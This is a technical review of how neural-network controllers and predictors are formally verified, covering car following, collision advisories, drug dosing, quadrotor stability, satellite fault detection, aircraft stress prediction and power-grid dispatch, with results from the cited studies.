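If both cars travel at 30 m/s, with T = 1 s and b = B = 5 m/s², the front car needs 90 m to stop. The controlled car needs 120 m if it holds its speed for one second before braking, and 155 m if it accelerates at 5 m/s² for that second. With a gap of 40 m, it may hold its speed or brake, but not accelerate. If its brakes guaranteed only 3 m/s², it would need 150 m even if it braked at once, and no action would be provably safe at that gap. The proof excludes such starting states because no controller could rule out a crash from them.

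In their specification for the case study, the organisers of a 2025 conference challenge suggested a similar distance formula called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. *Safety enforcement for autonomous vehicles using Asmeta* describes another team's run-time enforcer for the same challenge, based on that formula.

Prebet and colleagues proved that a controller that stays inside their envelope never causes a collision, for any values of the constants and on trips of any length, whether the controlled car is behind the other car or ahead of it. KeYmaera X checks all their proofs in about three minutes, though a person had to write the proof scripts.

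The squared speeds make a network hard to check because most verifiers accept only linear conditions. NCubeV, a tool from the same group, encloses each curve between straight-line pieces and passes the simplified problems to an ordinary verifier. It then tests each suspected counterexample against the original curve, so the approximation does not produce false alarms.

### Two networks that passed their simulations

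The first network had two layers of 256 neurons and chose between braking, idling and accelerating. NCubeV took 3.6 hours on the two-car case and listed 14,917 regions where the chosen action left the envelope. The proof does not cover such actions, and they may lead to a crash if the front car brakes hard enough.

So Prebet and colleagues started simulations from these regions. They recorded 538 crashes in the simulator's normal traffic and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop. Timely braking would have prevented all 538.

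They attribute the fault largely to training. The simulator's other cars follow a model built to study congestion and rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond when one does. Teuber and colleagues saw the same pattern in a network that steered a simulated airship. It performed very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because the wind changes it couldn't handle were rare.

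For the second network, Prebet and colleagues made emergency stops common in training and began 80% of the runs in states from which a crash was avoidable. They shrank the network to two layers of 16 neurons to make verification easier and assumed that full braking was always available. The network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car. NCubeV then searched situations with up to four cars ahead and found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations started in those regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. These counts don't give a crash rate, because every run began where the network was known to fail. They also don't show that the second network was worse than the first, because the two searches covered different situations.

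The run-time methods did better. Prebet and colleagues ran the first network 1,000 times in each kind of traffic, always starting from states where a crash was avoidable:

| | Network alone | With override | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic: average score | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Normal traffic: crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Front car brakes hard: average score | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |
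| Front car brakes hard: crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

The override lowered the score in normal traffic by about 5%, and the shield did not lower it. Neither required retraining. The advance proof was by far the most demanding of the three uses and never certified either network, but it revealed the failures that 1,000 ordinary simulations had missed.

This all depends on the network receiving positions and speeds as numbers. The formula uses a gap and two speeds, so a controller that read only camera images would need a separate, trustworthy measurement of those values before anyone could build a shield or state the property to prove.

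### Where the simulator departed from the specification

Prebet and colleagues had to retrain the networks because the ones supplied with the challenge didn't behave as its specification described. They found this by inspecting the simulator's settings by hand, and other differences when they tried to explain the crashes.

| Written specification | Simulator |
|---|---|
| "Brake" slows the car | "Brake" lowers a target speed, and the car may still be accelerating towards it |
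| The front car may brake at its physical limit | Front cars rarely brake hard |
| The controlled car can count only on minimum braking | Full braking is always available |
| Motion is continuous | Cars move in short steps |
| Many starting states are possible | Runs seem to start from a small subset of them |

If the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target speed of 20 m/s, the "brake" action lowers the target to 15 m/s, so the car still speeds up. A proof that assumes braking slows the car therefore does not apply to a network trained on such actions.

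In 181 of the second network's crashes in normal traffic, and 40 of its crashes behind a braking car, the simulated car would have crashed even if it had made an emergency stop, which the proof rules out. The error came from the simulator's use of Euler's method, which holds the speed constant during each step, so a braking car travels slightly too far. At ten steps per second, a car that brakes from 30 m/s at 5 m/s² overshoots by about 1.5 m. With finer steps, the crashes under emergency braking disappeared, but almost all of the network's own crashes remained.

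Prebet and colleagues favored the written specification throughout, and they admit that this choice won't always be justified. Neither document is evidence of how real cars behave. Still, the proof required comparing the two, which someone who only trained and tested in the simulator would have had little reason to do.

### The same method on vertical collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues also applied VerSAILLE to networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend, using an envelope that other researchers had already proved safe. Each network has 270 neurons and handles one previous advisory. The conditions were much more complicated than those for the highway controller. Naively rewriting them as simple questions could have produced up to 39 trillion questions, but the team's method needed about 19,000.

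| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
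| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the network's instruction to the pilot switches from climb to descend, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

The two proofs cover only intruders in level flight and leave out "clear of conflict" advisories. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples for the two networks proved safe as well. A change of advisory also switches control to a different network, so the whole system would stay safe over time only if all eight networks stayed in the envelope.

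But the list is exhaustive within its assumptions, which a list of sampled failures can't be. A manufacturer could use the exhaustive list to retrain the networks or to decide where a fallback should take over.

### A drug-dosing device

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to a simulated device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. A network takes the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight as input and returns a dose. The concentration must never exceed a safe maximum.

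After a dose, the concentration rises to a peak and then decays. Daggitt and colleagues assume that doses are far enough apart for every earlier dose to have passed its peak. The old drug can then only decline, so the total can never exceed the concentration at the moment of dosing plus the peak of the new dose. That gives the condition on the network:

current concentration + peak from the new dose ≤ safe maximum

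If the condition holds at every dose, then by induction the patient stays below the maximum indefinitely. Marabou, a network verifier, confirmed the condition for a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. The rest of the argument is a proof of about 1,200 lines in Rocq, a general-purpose proof assistant.

Daggitt and colleagues join the network result to the envelope proof in a new way. Teuber and colleagues had done this by hand, on paper. Daggitt and colleagues wrote the condition once, in a language called Vehicle, which translates it for both the verifier and Rocq. This removes the risk that the two halves use slightly different conditions, but the Rocq proof still depends on Vehicle and Marabou being correct, since Rocq does not check the verifier's work.

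The example has little medical content. The model treats the body as a single pool of blood, and Daggitt and colleagues built the network mainly to show that some network could satisfy the condition. The Rocq proof holds for almost any rates of absorption and elimination, but Marabou checked the network only for the rates entered, so a patient who clears the drug more slowly would need a new check. A network that never prescribed the drug would also pass, because the condition covers overdoses but not whether the treatment works.

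The condition is also equivalent to an upper limit on the dose. With the rates in the published example (3.5 for absorption and 4.5 for elimination), the peak is about 0.32 times the dose divided by the blood volume. A line of code that capped the dose at that limit would give the same protection for any network, but it would be one more component to trust.

### When the plant model is wrong

All these guarantees are proved for equations, so they hold for a real car or patient only if the equations describe it. The toy proof, for example, no longer applies if the controller is late. A car 10 m from zero that moves at −19 m/s for 0.6 seconds instead of 0.5 ends up at −1.4 m.

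One reply is to check the equations at run time. Besides the formula for the controller, ModelPlex can produce a model monitor, which tests whether the latest movement is consistent with the equations. If the toy car travels at −10 m/s for half a second, its position should drop from 10 m to 5 m. A reading of 4 m means the model is missing something. However, the monitor can detect a mismatch only after the movement has happened, and any fallback it triggers was proved safe using the same equations, which are now in doubt.

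In the highway study, the standard shield acts only while the model monitor is satisfied. In early experiments, the simulator departed from the equations so often that the shield would have been off in most situations. Prebet and colleagues therefore replaced the monitor with a weaker check that the car was in a state from which it could still avoid a crash. They also had to loosen the check's speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside them. The zero crash rates in the table are good test results, but the proof doesn't strictly cover the simulator that produced them.

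*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts from several models instead of one, each with its own proved controller. The system takes only actions that are safe under every model not yet ruled out, and it discards a model when an observation contradicts it. It can also favour actions that help distinguish the models. The guarantee holds only if the set contains an accurate model, so this approach weakens the original assumption without removing it. A large set is also restrictive, since an action that is unsafe under one pessimistic model is excluded even if it is safe under all the others.

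Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, deal with that caution by leaving some quantities in the proof unknown and measuring them in operation. In one of their examples, a train must stop before a fixed point, but its exact response to the brakes is unknown. From 40 m/s, a shield that can assume only 0.5 m/s² of braking must start to slow the train 1,600 m before that point. Once measurements support 0.8 m/s², 1,000 m is enough. They require that new knowledge can only enlarge the set of safe states, so learning never makes the train's current state unsafe. Because measurements are noisy, the guarantee is probabilistic, and it still rests on assumptions about the form of the unknown response and the size of the noise.

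Arithmetic is another gap, as it was for ordinary network proofs. The VeriPhy tool can generate monitors whose machine arithmetic is proved correct, but Prebet and colleagues used a plain Python version for their tests. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) addresses safety over unlimited time for controllers that run in finite precision.

Making the plant model more realistic is not always possible either. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) studies a drone modelled on a gliding seed, whose flight equations are too complex for tools like KeYmaera X. The researchers therefore split the problem into two easier ones, one that left out the flight dynamics and one that covered only a limited time.

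## A quadrotor and a satellite: when the formulas are harder to verify than the network

The gliding drone's flight equations were too complex for KeYmaera X, and formulas have made other hybrid models hard to verify too. The quadrotor benchmark in VNN-COMP replaces a drone's equations of motion with a small network that approximates them. In a satellite fault detector, hand-written signal processing prevented a proof of the whole system, although the two networks that follow it were easy to verify.

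### Proving that a drone returns to hover

A gust pushes a hovering drone off its position, and its controller should bring it back. To prove that it always does, engineers look for a Lyapunov function. This is an energy-like quantity V that is zero at the hover point, positive everywhere else and smaller after every time step. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on the α,β-CROWN verifier, write the last requirement as

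V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

Here x is the drone's state, g(x) is its state one step later under the controller, and κ is a small positive number. V falls by at least the fraction κ at every step, so it shrinks towards zero and the drone approaches hover.

The condition often holds only near the resting point. For example, if a system's state x becomes x² at each step, with V(x) = x² and κ = 0.19, the condition is x⁴ ≤ 0.81x², which holds when x lies between −0.9 and 0.9. A system that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.64, 0.41 and 0.17, while one that starts at 1.5 moves to 2.25 and then 5.06. The region of attraction is the set of states from which the system returns to the resting point. Here it is every x between −1 and 1, and the proof certifies most of it.

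Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN accept only box-shaped input sets, for example [−2, 2], and the condition fails in parts of that box. Li and colleagues therefore check a weaker condition with a cut-off ρ: for every x in the box, either V(x) is at least ρ, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state is still in the box. The toy system passes with ρ = 0.81. Any state in the box with V below ρ then moves to another such state, so checking one step gives a guarantee for unlimited time.

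The verifier bounds both sides of the condition and splits the box until every piece passes. The pieces around the resting point are the hardest to verify because both sides shrink to zero there, leaving almost no margin. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), Yang, Dai and colleagues made the verifier split more often near that point and found the largest workable ρ by bisection. Li and colleagues suggest allowing a tiny tolerance or leaving out a small neighbourhood of the resting point.

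### A quadrotor without its equations

A quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane has six state variables: its horizontal position, height and tilt, and the rate at which each changes. In the textbook equations, its horizontal acceleration is the thrust times the sine of the tilt, divided by the mass. The controller network sets the thrust, so the verifier has to bound the product of an uncertain thrust and the sine of an uncertain tilt.

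Linear bounds fit products badly. If a and b both lie in [−1, 1], the tightest linear bounds on a·b allow any value in [−1, 1] at a = b = 0, where the product is 0. Halving both ranges to [−0.5, 0.5] narrows this to [−0.25, 0.25]. Further splitting shrinks the gap but never closes it, whereas a relu becomes exactly linear once splitting restricts its input to one side of zero.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed a quadrotor benchmark that kept the real equations, which Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. The 2025 version, LSNC-ReLU, uses the imitation network. According to Kaulen and colleagues, each instance concerns a random ring of states where V lies between two chosen values.

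Removing the sines and products did not help most verifiers. In 2026 only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any instances. In the results Ladner and colleagues published, NNV refuted nine instances and PyRAT eight, but neither proved any, although both handle much larger ACAS Xu networks. One likely reason is that the Lyapunov condition compares two nearly equal numbers, so even slightly loose bounds can't prove it.

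A proof about one ring also does not cover the other rings. The two successful tools found violations in 12 of the 80 rings, so the benchmark is a test of verifiers rather than a safety certificate for a drone.

### What would carry the proof back to the real drone

The proofs for the other 68 rings carry over to the real equations only with a bound on the imitation network's error. Suppose somebody proves that the real next state and the imitated one never differ by more than δ anywhere in the region, and that V changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state. Then, for the real drone,

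V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + Lδ

V still falls wherever V(x) is greater than Lδ/κ. With κ = 0.1 and Lδ = 0.002, V falls towards 0.02 and stays near there, so the drone settles close to hover but perhaps not exactly at it. With Lδ = 0.2 the threshold would be 2, and a certified region that ends at V = 1 would guarantee nothing.

Li and colleagues prove a more general version of this result that allows a bounded disturbance at every step. α,β-CROWN can check its conditions directly by treating the disturbance as extra inputs.

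δ has to bound the error at every state and every thrust the controller may choose, so a small average error on test data isn't enough. Proving such a bound means dealing with the sines and products again. But this proof is simpler because it involves neither the controller nor V, and the same δ would hold for every controller that stays within the same range of thrusts. The published description of LSNC-ReLU does not give a δ.

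### Verifying the equations directly

The alternative is to give the verifier the real equations. α,β-CROWN accepts any function built from elementary operations, and Li and colleagues list sines, cosines, products, divisions, exponentials and square roots among those it supports. It can process tens of thousands of pieces of the region at once on a graphics processor.

The running time depends heavily on how the developers trained the network that goes with the equations. α,β-CROWN's bounds are differentiable, so training can push them in the right direction, a technique called certified training. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, used it for the planar quadrotor, with these results:

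| What the controller receives | Verification time, earlier method | Verification time, certified training | Growth of the certified region |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact state | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 16 times |
| Sensor readings, from which it estimates the state | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times |

Certified training splits the region into pieces, and the final check can reuse them. Without those pieces, the check of the sensor-based quadrotor timed out.

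That sensor-based planar quadrotor is the largest system Shi and colleagues tried. A drone that moves freely in three dimensions has twelve state variables instead of six. Halving each variable's range once gives 64 pieces with six variables and 4,096 with twelve, so the computation needed can grow quickly.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) reports results for systems with up to 72 dimensions. Its tool, DiffReach, computes a set that contains every state a system could reach within a limited time. It uses simple polynomials plus an error interval for the equations and the same kind of linear bounds as α,β-CROWN for the networks, because simple polynomials give loose bounds when they pass through a network and more accurate ones take too much computation. The error can still build up over long periods, so a result in 72 dimensions doesn't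 replace a Lyapunov proof, which has no time limit.

### A fault detector for satellite wheels

A reaction wheel is a motor-driven disk that turns a satellite by changing speed. Its bearings wear out, and nobody can replace them in orbit. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that reads a record of the wheel's spin rate and friction. The detector reports either that the wheel is healthy or that it has one of four faults (A to D), each at one of three levels of urgency.

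The detector starts from a simple physical model, in which friction has two parts. Dry friction has a fixed strength and always opposes the motion, and viscous friction grows in proportion to the spin rate. The detector works as follows:

1. It fits the model to short stretches of the record and cuts the record wherever the fit gets worse, since that suggests a jump in dry friction.
2. It compares the average of each friction coefficient with fixed thresholds to find faults A and B.
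3. For faults C and D it sorts the jumps by size into two histograms, and a separate neural network classifies each histogram. Each network has one hidden layer of ten neurons.

The detector flagged 99.6% of the faulty records in its validation data. Longuet and colleagues wanted to prove that a small disturbance of a record never changes the detector's answer for faults C and D. The proof requires the set of all histograms that the disturbed record could produce. They could not compute this set because the mathematics in the processing code was too complex and they knew of no formal analysis tool for Python, the language it is written in.

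They approximated the set instead by disturbing each record ten times, running the processing code on each copy, and noting the lowest and highest value in every bin. Then they used the verifier Marabou to check whether any histogram between those limits would get a different label. The networks are small enough that Marabou could always reach an answer.

The weak point is the set of histograms. An eleventh disturbed copy might fall outside the limits, and the limits also admit histograms that no real record would produce. Longuet and colleagues acknowledge both problems but found that the limits changed little after ten copies. A proof still covers only an estimated set of inputs, and a counterexample may be a histogram that no wheel could generate.

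The results varied by type of disturbance:

- The networks tolerated uniform noise better than Gaussian noise of similar strength, and Poisson noise was the hardest. Under strong Poisson noise the share of faults that the networks might miss reached 100%.
- Removing up to half the data points made little difference for most classes.
- Scaling the whole signal by more than 2% often changed the label, but mostly from one urgency level to another. The networks still usually recognised that there was a fault.

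Longuet and colleagues also found conditions on the histogram that guarantee the network's label. For the mildest level of fault C, for instance, each bin must stay under a set limit, and a weighted sum of the bins must lie between 1.32 and 1.83. These conditions cover 89% of the correctly classified histograms at that level. An onboard program could test each new histogram, and if it met the conditions, the guarantee would hold however the processing code had produced it. The guaranteed label could still be the wrong diagnosis. Longuet and colleagues found no such conditions for the middle level of fault C or for any level of fault D.

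### An all-neural stress predictor at Airbus

*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda et al., 2024) verifies a system with no formulas. Airbus uses simulations to calculate the stress that loads put on aircraft parts, but the simulations are too slow for tracking every aircraft in a fleet. A surrogate neural network approximates them, predicting 81 stresses from 216 loads. It has two hidden layers of 165 neurons each and about 77,000 parameters, far more than the satellite networks.

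The specification lets every load vary by up to 5%. Each predicted stress must stay within 5% of its original value, or within 1 unit if that value was 10 or less. Before using formal methods, Airbus had checked this by random sampling. Ducoffe and colleagues ran three tools on 1,000 test points, starting with the one that needs the least computation. They used an attack to search for a violation, then CROWN's linear bounds to try to prove that none exists, and then an exact integer-programming solver to decide the remaining cases.

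| | Trained for 2 epochs | Trained for 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found by the attack | 442 | 448 |
| Proved by linear bounds | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by the exact solver | 4 | 23 |
| Time, exact solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |
| Time, all three tools in order | 16.6 s | 320 s |

The three tools together left no point undecided. They were 16 times faster on the lightly trained network and about three times faster on the network trained for longer, where the exact solver took 307 of the 320 seconds to check the last 23 points. Longer training did not make the predictions more stable.

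The correct physics could also violate this specification, so a violation doesn't show that the network is wrong. If a stress is the difference between two loads, 100 − 80 = 20, then raising the first by 5% and lowering the second by 5% gives 105 − 76 = 29, a rise of 45%. Ducoffe and colleagues say that the limits may need loosening. The proofs also don't show that the network is accurate, since a network that always predicted the same stresses would pass every test.

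### What makes a formula easy to verify

Ducoffe and colleagues covered their whole system, while Longuet and colleagues covered only the last stage of theirs. The tasks differ, and nobody built both a hybrid and an all-neural version of either system, so this is not a controlled comparison. Comparing the operations a verifier has to handle is more useful.

| Operation | Where it appears | What splitting the inputs achieves |
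|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Every network layer | Exact without splitting |
| Relu | All the networks in this section | Exact once a piece is on one side of zero |
| Product or sine | Quadrotor equations | The gap shrinks but does not close |
| Sorting into bins | Satellite histograms | Uncertain wherever a piece straddles the edge of a bin |
| Choosing where to cut a record | Satellite signal processing | A separate case for each possible set of cuts |

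The code around the satellite's physical model is harder to verify than the model itself. If the spin rates are known exactly and the cuts are fixed, fitting the friction equation only requires weighted sums of the friction readings, which a verifier could treat as one more network layer. But the surrounding code also sorts jumps into a histogram. If a bin ends at 0.100, noise that raises a jump from 0.099 to 0.101 moves it to the next bin. With 20 jumps in the histogram, that lowers one bin by 0.05 and raises the next by 0.05.

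Longuet and colleagues note that nobody designed the detector with verification in mind. A version that used fixed cuts and split each jump between the two nearest bins would be much closer to what verifiers accept, but it might be worse at finding faults.

Where the formula sits in the system also affects how hard verification is. The clip on a learned correction was easy to verify because it was the last step, so the proof could ignore everything before it. In the quadrotor, the network's output enters the equations and the result enters V, so loose bounds at one stage carry into the next. The state also appears on both sides of the Lyapunov condition, and a verifier that doesn't track that dependence gets much looser bounds.

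Li and colleagues point out that integer programming suits shallow piecewise-linear networks, while sum-of-squares programming suits polynomials. A system that mixes polynomials, sines and ReLUs fits neither method, even if each part would be easy to verify on its own.

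## Power grid dispatch: the same network trained with and without physics

In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) trained networks on the same task with and without the problem's equations in the training loss, then computed the worst violation each network could cause. This was closer to a controlled comparison than the satellite and Airbus studies. Including the equations lowered the worst violation by about 60% but did not make the proof easier.

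### Meeting demand at the lowest cost

A grid operator has to decide how much each power station produces. Optimal power flow is the problem of meeting demand as cheaply as possible without exceeding the limits of any station or line. Suppose a town needs 80 MW. Station A produces power at $10 per MWh, up to 50 MW, and station B at $30, up to 100 MW. The cheapest plan takes 50 MW from A and 30 MW from B and costs $1,400 an hour. If the line from A can carry only 40 MW, the cheapest plan takes 40 MW from each and costs $1,600 an hour.

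Real grids have hundreds or thousands of buses, the nodes where lines, generators and loads meet. The exact equations for how power flows through them contain products of voltages, which makes the full dispatch problem, AC optimal power flow, slow to solve, so operators often use a linear approximation called DC optimal power flow. Despite its name, it still describes an alternating-current grid.

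Operators solve these problems for many possible combinations of demand and renewable output. A neural network trained on solved examples can produce answers 100 to 1,000 times faster, but for some loads its answers may exceed a generator's capacity or overload a line.

### Turning a network into an integer program

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, showed how to compute the largest violation a trained network can cause over all permitted loads. A relu network consists of weighted sums, which are already linear, and relus, which are not. Suppose the input z to one neuron always lies between −3 and 5. Its output y = max(0, z) is then equivalent to these conditions:

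y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ z + 3(1 − b), y ≤ 5b, with b equal to 0 or 1

If b is 0, the last inequality forces y to be 0, so y ≥ z means z cannot be positive. If b is 1, the third inequality becomes y ≤ z, so y equals z, and z cannot be negative. The variable b records which side of zero the neuron is on.

Writing every neuron this way turns the network into linear conditions with one yes-or-no variable per neuron. A solver then looks for the permitted loads that push a generator furthest past its limit, a problem called a mixed-integer linear program. If y were the output of a generator rated at 4 MW, the largest violation would be 1 MW, at z = 5.

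Solvers start by letting b take fractional values. At z = 1, setting b to 0.5 allows y to reach 2.5 instead of 1, so the first upper limit on the violation is too high. Branch and bound on variables like b then lowers this limit until it meets the worst violation the solver has found. The solver then has the exact worst violation and the loads that cause it. If it stops early, the upper limit is still valid.

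Venzke and colleagues applied this to seven grids with 9 to 300 buses, letting each load vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. On the 118-bus grid, the worst generator violation in 100,000 sampled cases was 149 MW, but the computed worst case was 998 MW, almost a quarter of the grid's maximum load. The worst line violation was 16 MW in the samples and 511 MW in the computation. For the 57-bus grid, they certified that no permitted load would overload a line. The calculations took about five minutes per network on a laptop.

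The worst cases lay at the edges of the permitted range. On three grids, narrowing the range from 60–100% to 68–92% cut every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size, so a developer can improve the guarantee by training on a wider range than the network will face in use.

The guarantees are slightly less exact than they appear. To speed up the solver, Venzke and colleagues fixed the state of the roughly 57% of neurons that never switched between active and inactive in the sampled cases. A neuron could still switch at a load they did not sample. Fixing only the neurons whose proved bounds lie entirely on one side of zero would avoid this problem.

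### Putting the optimality conditions in the loss

Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis used the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that an optimal plan must satisfy. They require supply to equal demand and the plan to respect every limit. Each limit also has a price, the money that one more unit of capacity would save. In the town example without the line limit, one more megawatt at A would replace a megawatt from B and save $20, so the price of A's limit is $20. A limit can have a price above zero only if the plan reaches it.

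A plan that takes 45 MW from A and 35 MW from B violates that last condition, because A has 5 MW to spare although its limit has a price of 20. The product of the two, 100, measures the error, and the plan costs exactly $100 more than the best one. In the DC problem, any plan that satisfies all the conditions is optimal.

The training loss summed the errors in these conditions, using a second network to predict the prices, so training could include loads that had not been solved. Of 100,000 random loads, 50% were used for training without solved answers, 20% for training with them, and 30% for measuring average errors. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis also trained versions whose extra loss term penalised only violations of the generator limits, with an absolute, squared or exponential penalty. The network that predicted the generator outputs had three hidden layers of 20 neurons.

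| Grid | Extra term in the loss | Average error | Worst generator violation | Worst line violation | Worst extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | None | 0.23% | 365 MW | 146 MW | 10% |
| | Generator limits (exponential) | 0.10% | 144 MW | 87 MW | 11% |
| | All KKT conditions | 0.12% | 133 MW | 54 MW | 9% |
| 118 buses | None | 0.68% | 572 MW | 252 MW | 13% |
| | Generator limits (exponential) | 1.01% | 177 MW | 114 MW | 17% |
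| | All KKT conditions | 1.24% | 209 MW | 95 MW | 7% |
| 162 buses | None | 3.48% | 1,725 MW | 1,224 MW | 58% |
| | Generator limits (exponential) | 3.30% | 672 MW | 657 MW | 65% |
| | All KKT conditions | 3.11% | 696 MW | 475 MW | 69% |

The worst cases in the table are computed over all permitted loads. The full conditions reduced the worst generator and line violations by 60–64% on every grid.

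Penalising only the generator limits often made the plans worse. With the exponential penalty, the worst extra cost rose on all three grids. On the 118-bus grid, the largest error in any generator's output also grew, from 542% to 658% of that generator's operating range. This is probably because a limit penalty doesn't depend on a plan's cost. The 45/35 plan breaks no limit, so its penalty is zero. The best plans also tend to run cheap generators at full power, and a strong penalty pushes the network away from that level.

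Training with the full conditions also made some results worse. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis write that the worst extra cost improved on all three grids, but their table shows it rising from 58% to 69% on the largest. The average error nearly doubled on the 118-bus grid. The average extra cost fell from 0.15% to 0.01% on the 39-bus grid but rose from 0.45% to 0.49% on the 162-bus grid. The 8.28% average they report for the 118-bus grid is probably a mistake, since it exceeds the 7% worst case computed for the same network.

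The comparison also somewhat favoured the network trained with physics, because Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis tried several weightings of the extra terms and kept the one with the lowest worst-case generator violation. A plain network has no such weighting to tune. Other choices also matter a good deal. On the 118-bus grid, Venzke and colleagues' plain networks, which were wider but had 80% of their weights set to zero, had a worst case of 998 MW, compared with 572 MW for the plain network in this comparison. The two results differ by a factor of 1.7 without any physics, while adding the KKT conditions made a difference of a factor of 2.7. The direction of the result has some support from a separate group. In *Physics-informed machine learning with optimization-based guarantees*, Jalving, Eydenberg and colleagues found that training with physics gave better accuracy with limited data and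 better worst-case guarantees on grids with 14 and 118 buses.

### The same proof for both networks

The conditions and the network that predicts the prices are used only during training. In both cases, the network being verified is a plain one with 60 hidden neurons, so the integer program has up to 60 yes-or-no variables whether or not the training used physics. A developer who retrains the network has to run the proof again and may get a worse result.

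The remaining violations are also too large to ignore, since a 696 MW excess is comparable to the output of a large power station. Clipping each generator's output to its limits would prevent generator violations whatever the network's weights, but supply might then no longer match demand. Grids usually rely on one balancing generator to correct such a mismatch, and Venzke and colleagues found the worst violation at that generator in 18 of their 35 networks.

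### When the grid equations are no longer linear

The DC formula for line flows is linear, so it adds little difficulty to the integer program. The AC formula is nonlinear because it multiplies voltages together. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, repeated the comparison on the AC problem, tuning the physics-informed networks once for average error and once for the worst case. Each cell below gives the average error and the worst generator violation.

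| Grid | Plain network | Physics, tuned for average error | Physics, tuned for worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 0.59%, 0.09 MW | 0.42%, 0.08 MW | 0.60%, 0.01 MW |
| 39 buses | 0.89%, 246 MW | 0.70%, 184 MW | 2.17%, 129 MW |
| 118 buses | 1.07%, 266 MW | 0.84%, 187 MW | 1.04%, 141 MW |
| 162 buses | 2.22%, 2,771 MW | 2.00%, 1,029 MW | 2.27%, 899 MW |

Training with physics reduced both average error and violations on every grid when the tuning targeted average error. Tuning for the worst case reduced violations further but usually lost the accuracy gain. On the 39-bus grid, the average error was more than double that of the network trained without physics.

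The generator results were still easy to prove because generator outputs come straight from the network. For line flows, the solver also had to handle the AC equations. It finished on the 14-bus grid, where the worst violation was 38 MVA for the plain network and 34 MVA for the best physics-informed one, but had not finished after five hours on the other three grids. As with the quadrotor, the products in the formula were the obstacle, and adding physics to the loss did not remove them.

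### Training against the proved worst case

A more direct approach puts the worst case in the loss. In *Minimizing Worst-Case Violations of Neural Networks*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) solved the integer program during training to find the worst loads and the state of each neuron at those loads. They then held those states fixed, which left a linear program that could be differentiated during training. The method covered only generator limits, and solving an integer program at every step was slow.

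*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) replaced the integer program with CROWN's linear bounds, a form of the certified training used for the quadrotor, and handled grids of 793 buses. It compared two designs. In the first, a network predicts generator settings and a conventional solver computes the rest of the grid's state. In the second, a network predicts the voltage at every bus, and explicit formulas turn the voltages into currents, line flows and generator outputs.

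The first design's line flows could not be verified with bound propagation, which could not pass through a solver that repeats its calculation until it converges. The second design's explicit formulas allowed the verifier to check generator, voltage and line limits. Giraud and colleagues wrote those formulas to suit the verifier, splitting each voltage into two perpendicular components to avoid sines and cosines. For training, they replaced the length of a pair of components, √(a² + b²), with the larger component plus 0.414 times the smaller. This never underestimates the length, and for components of 3 and 4 it gives 5.24 instead of 5.

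All the voltage networks had physics penalties in their loss, and half also had a penalty on the proved worst case. After training, α,β-CROWN checked the networks against the original equations, and a binary search found the smallest violation limit that α,β-CROWN could certify in the time allowed. The table gives the voltage networks' results in per-unit values, where 1 is the nominal voltage or, usually, 100 MW of power. The first number in each cell is for physics penalties alone, and the second is with the worst-case penalty added.

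| Grid | Worst generator violation in 5,000 tests | Certified limit on generator violation | Certified limit on voltage violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.10 → 0.30 | 68.89 → 0.73 | 3.44 → 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 1.21 → 1.48 | 70.98 → 2.32 | 1.32 → 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 3.80 → 3.70 | 171.85 → 17.20 | 2.73 → 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.75 → 0.76 | 3,820 → 4.66 | 53.0 → 0.35 |

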